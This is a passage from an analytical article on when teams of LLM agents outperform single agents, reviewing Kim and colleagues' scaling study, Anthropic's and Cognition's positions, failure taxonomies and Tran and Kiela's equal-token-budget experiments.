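| 45% or more | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Part of this pattern could be chance. With 20 tasks per pair, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A single agent that scored low by chance lands in the first row and makes its teams look good, and one that scored high by chance lands in the second. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results also favours the teams, so the last column is a better guide than the one before it.

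The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They describe the threshold as their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004 from a test that allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. But that p-value is for the single agent's success rate alone, which they had earlier described as a proxy for task difficulty, so it means roughly that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. The claim about diminishing returns depends on a different term, the single agent's success rate multiplied by the logarithm of the number of agents. In the same test, that term has a p-value of 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. The 45% threshold is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't an established boundary. On Workbench, for instance, the decentralized team still gained a little although the single agent started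 at 62.9%.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's most quotable figures concern error amplification: 17.2 times for independent teams, where nobody checks the workers, and 4.4 times for centralized teams, where an orchestrator reviews their results. The first version of the paper defined amplification as a ratio of failure rates:

A = E_team / E_single

Based on the published success rates, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams, the ratio is 1.01. A ratio of 17.2 is impossible because it would require a failure rate above 900%.

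The revised version resolves this by separating two measures. The large figures are now called "trace-level" amplification, which Kim and colleagues calculate from the tokens in execution traces (records of what agents write and do during a run). A second, task-level measure compares final outcomes. An independent team may therefore produce many more errors during a run, but it does not give 17 times as many wrong answers.

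The same study also used a third measure, the rate of factual errors. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralized teams therefore reduce errors by this measure, although they amplify them by another. Independent teams do worse than centralized ones on all of the measures, and that comparison is safer to rely on than either multiple. Even the trace-level figures predict success poorly. Decentralized teams have an amplification of 7.8, higher than that of centralized teams, but also the highest average success rate of the five arrangements.

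### Predicting which arrangement will work

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as error amplification. They published it in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026 after adding the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

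| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Variation explained in held-out results (R²) | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Do errors do more harm when there are more tools? | Yes (p = 0.007) | No clear effect (p = 0.332) |
| Success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting | Predicted well (R² = 0.89) | Hard to predict |
| Best arrangement picked | 87% | 87% |

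An R² of 0.373 means that the equation explains about 37% of the variation in success rates. R² rises to 0.413 if the researchers measure a model's ability by its average success as a single agent instead of by general test scores. The coordination measures probably add less than their number suggests, because each has one fixed value per arrangement, which the researchers reused for the two new benchmarks.

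The equation can fit only modestly and still choose correctly 87% of the time, because choosing requires only the right order. For example, if it predicts 60% for a centralized team and 50% for a single agent, and the true rates are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high but the choice is right. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a simpler model based only on general ability was right 54% of the time. But the 87% comes from held-out configurations on the same benchmarks used to fit the equation, so the fitting data already included teams' good results on finance questions and bad results on PlanCraft.

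The equation did much worse when Kim and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three models they had left out of the fitting.

| Model | Single agent | Hybrid team (predicted best) | Best actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

The equation picked the wrong arrangement all three times, and for GPT-5.2 its choice was worse than using one agent. Developers also usually have a newer model and a task of their own. They would learn more by trying one agent and one or two teams on a sample of real tasks than by relying on the equation.

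### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two companies that build agents came to represent the opposing views. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sends subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search in parallel. According to the account Willison quotes, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the list among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

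Anthropic also reported that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. According to ZenML, a software company that collects case studies, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% result therefore shows that the team was better, but not that a single agent with four times its usual token budget would have been worse. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that such teams suit research that divides into parallel strands, and are less effective for tasks whose parts depend closely on one another, such as coding.

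Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". His first principle, as summarised in *Cognition / Devin*, is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". A subagent that receives only a short description of its subtask has no information about what other agents have already decided, and may misinterpret its job. In an interview published by jxnl.co as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost as it is passed along.

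For example, if two subagents each translate half of the supply contract, one may write "indemnizar" and the other "resarcir". Each half is correct by itself, but a lawyer could reasonably ask whether the two verbs create different duties. An orchestrator that sets the translation beforehand avoids this problem, but only for the terms it identifies.

The companies disagreed less than their headlines implied, since Anthropic's evidence came from search tasks and Cognition's argument was about writing code. Their positions moved closer in 2026. Anthropic published a guide in January. According to the technology blog gu-log (2026), its core argument is that most people don't need several agents, but it lists three situations in which they help: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when parts need specialists.

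Cognition (2026) announced in April that it now uses several agents in a few specific ways. On Cognition's blog, Yan describes a "narrower class" of systems that works, in which agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In other words, many agents may read and advise, but only one changes the code. gu-log lists three patterns:

- a reviewer that starts with an empty history checks code written by another agent;
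- an agent asks a model from another leading developer for advice;
- a manager agent divides a large job among other agents and combines their results.

The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, and 58% of those bugs are severe, according to ZenML. These figures show that review is useful, but they don't include a comparison with a single agent that reviews its own code using the same number of tokens. The manager pattern also appears to conflict with the single-writer rule, because Cognition's blog describes a team of Devins working in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. Presumably each one writes code, so the rule must mean that no two agents change the same piece of work at once.

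### How teams fail

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Kim and colleagues use the catalogue, report high agreement on its categories (Cohen's κ of 0.88) and sort the failures into three groups. The examples here apply them to the supply contract.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody told the translator which country's law applies |
| Misalignment between agents | The reviewer overrides a term that the translator had looked up |
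| Verification | The final check approves "podrá" although the English has "shall" |

Only the second group is specific to teams. A single agent can also receive bad instructions or approve its own mistake, so a count of failures in multi-agent systems doesn't show how many of them a single agent would have avoided. Kim and colleagues measured the failures that only teams have, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which combine the links of the other two.

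Failures are also harder to trace in a team than with a single agent, where a developer has only one history to read. Qi and colleagues describe how an invented fact or misdirected message can pass through several rounds until its origin is hard to identify. If the Spanish contract contains the wrong word for "loss", the error might have come from the agent that searched the termbase, the orchestrator that summarised the result or the editor that chose a synonym.

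### Debate, voting and equal budgets

Debate requires agents to read one another's answers, so it is worth using only if it is more accurate than a majority vote over separate answers. A 2023 study by Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate doesn't reliably beat such a vote and that results depend heavily on the task and settings.

A stricter comparison limits one agent and a team to the same total number of thinking tokens, the tokens that a system uses for reasoning before its final answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes this comparison with four models and two sets of questions that need several facts in a row. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and passes each worker's result to the next. In the ensemble, several workers answer separately and a judge picks the best answer. The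 table gives average accuracy.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. Debate was clearly better than the ensemble on small budgets, but the two were level at 10,000 tokens. The ensemble relies on a judge instead of a majority vote, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about voting.

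Under the same 1,000-token limit, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning per question, and the sequential team wrote about twice as many. The single agent was still more accurate, so this imbalance strengthens the result. One notable exception to the overall pattern was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, where debate beat the standard single agent by three to five points at every limit from 500 tokens up, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. Telling the single agent to list possible interpretations before answering reduced that lead.

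Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent has, and M the messages that a team writes from that context. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then decide exactly as the team would. The best possible decision based on C is therefore at least as good as the best one based on M.

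The proof is sound, but it relies on two conditions that often fail in practice. First, the single agent must use its context perfectly, whereas real models overlook things in long texts. Second, the team's messages must come from information that the single agent also has. This holds for Tran and Kiela's questions, which involve no tools, but not when three agents each read twenty different documents and a single agent has time for only twenty. Tran and Kiela's questions aren't agentic by Kim and colleagues' criteria, so the experiment doesn't contradict the gains on Finance Agent.

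### Lost context and added breadth

The most common explanation for these mixed results is that agents dividing a task can search more places together, but each has less context about the others' work. A team should then do better than a single agent when the parts of the task are independent, and worse when each step depends on the last. The results on Finance Agent and PlanCraft fit this explanation closely, as do Anthropic's list of board members and Cognition's rule about a single writer.

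Separate histories can even save tokens. In the earlier example of an agent with 2,000 tokens of instructions that adds 500 tokens per turn, twenty turns meant reading 135,000 input tokens. Four agents that take five turns each would read

4 × (5 × 2,000 + 500 × 5 × 4 / 2) = 60,000

tokens, because none of them rereads the others' work. The saving disappears if the agents have to exchange long reports or repeat one another's searches, and in practice Anthropic's teams used far more tokens than single agents.

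Several results don't fit the explanation so well. Independent teams did 35% worse than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus, a web search benchmark where breadth should have helped because three agents can look in three places. Their aggregator joined the results without comparing them, so the extra findings may have been of little use. Tran and Kiela's analysis of 1,175 questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash also suggests that choosing among findings is harder than gathering them. The sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, whether or not it reached the right answer. It correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but missed 124 that the single agent got right. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team.

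Teams can also lose less context than a single agent. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents failed to use a fact that had already come up in the run. Single agents did this in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, centralized teams in 8.3% and decentralized teams in 11.2%. At least on these tasks, an orchestrator that rereads and combines the workers' findings apparently recovers more context than dividing the work loses. Sometimes having less context helps, as with Cognition's reviewer.

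A related claim is that teams help when one agent's context fills up with irrelevant material, the first situation in Anthropic's guide. Tran and Kiela tested this with a small model, Qwen3-30B, by damaging the text it received. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is much closer to real work, the single agent stayed ahead, though its lead shrank. These results support the claim only weakly, but the team worked through a fixed sequence of steps. A subagent that reads the irrelevant material separately and returns a short answer might do better.

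The best team size is also unclear. Kim and colleagues argue that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Yet in their test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Weaker models may need more attempts to find the answer, which would also fit the idea that teams help most where a single agent often fails.

Developers also have to decide where to put the strongest model. Anthropic's research system uses it as the lead agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, Kim and colleagues found that using stronger models as the workers was slightly better for all three companies' models. With Claude, for example, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored 42%, compared with 37% for weak workers under a strong orchestrator. The differences are small, but they suggest that finding the right information contributed more than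 dividing up the search.

Most of these experiments used models trained to work alone and assigned them team roles through prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to last, citing job advertisements for multi-agent research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training could teach a model what to include in a message and when to ask another agent a question, which might reduce the loss of context. Such training would help less on a task like PlanCraft, where a second agent has little to do until the first has finished.
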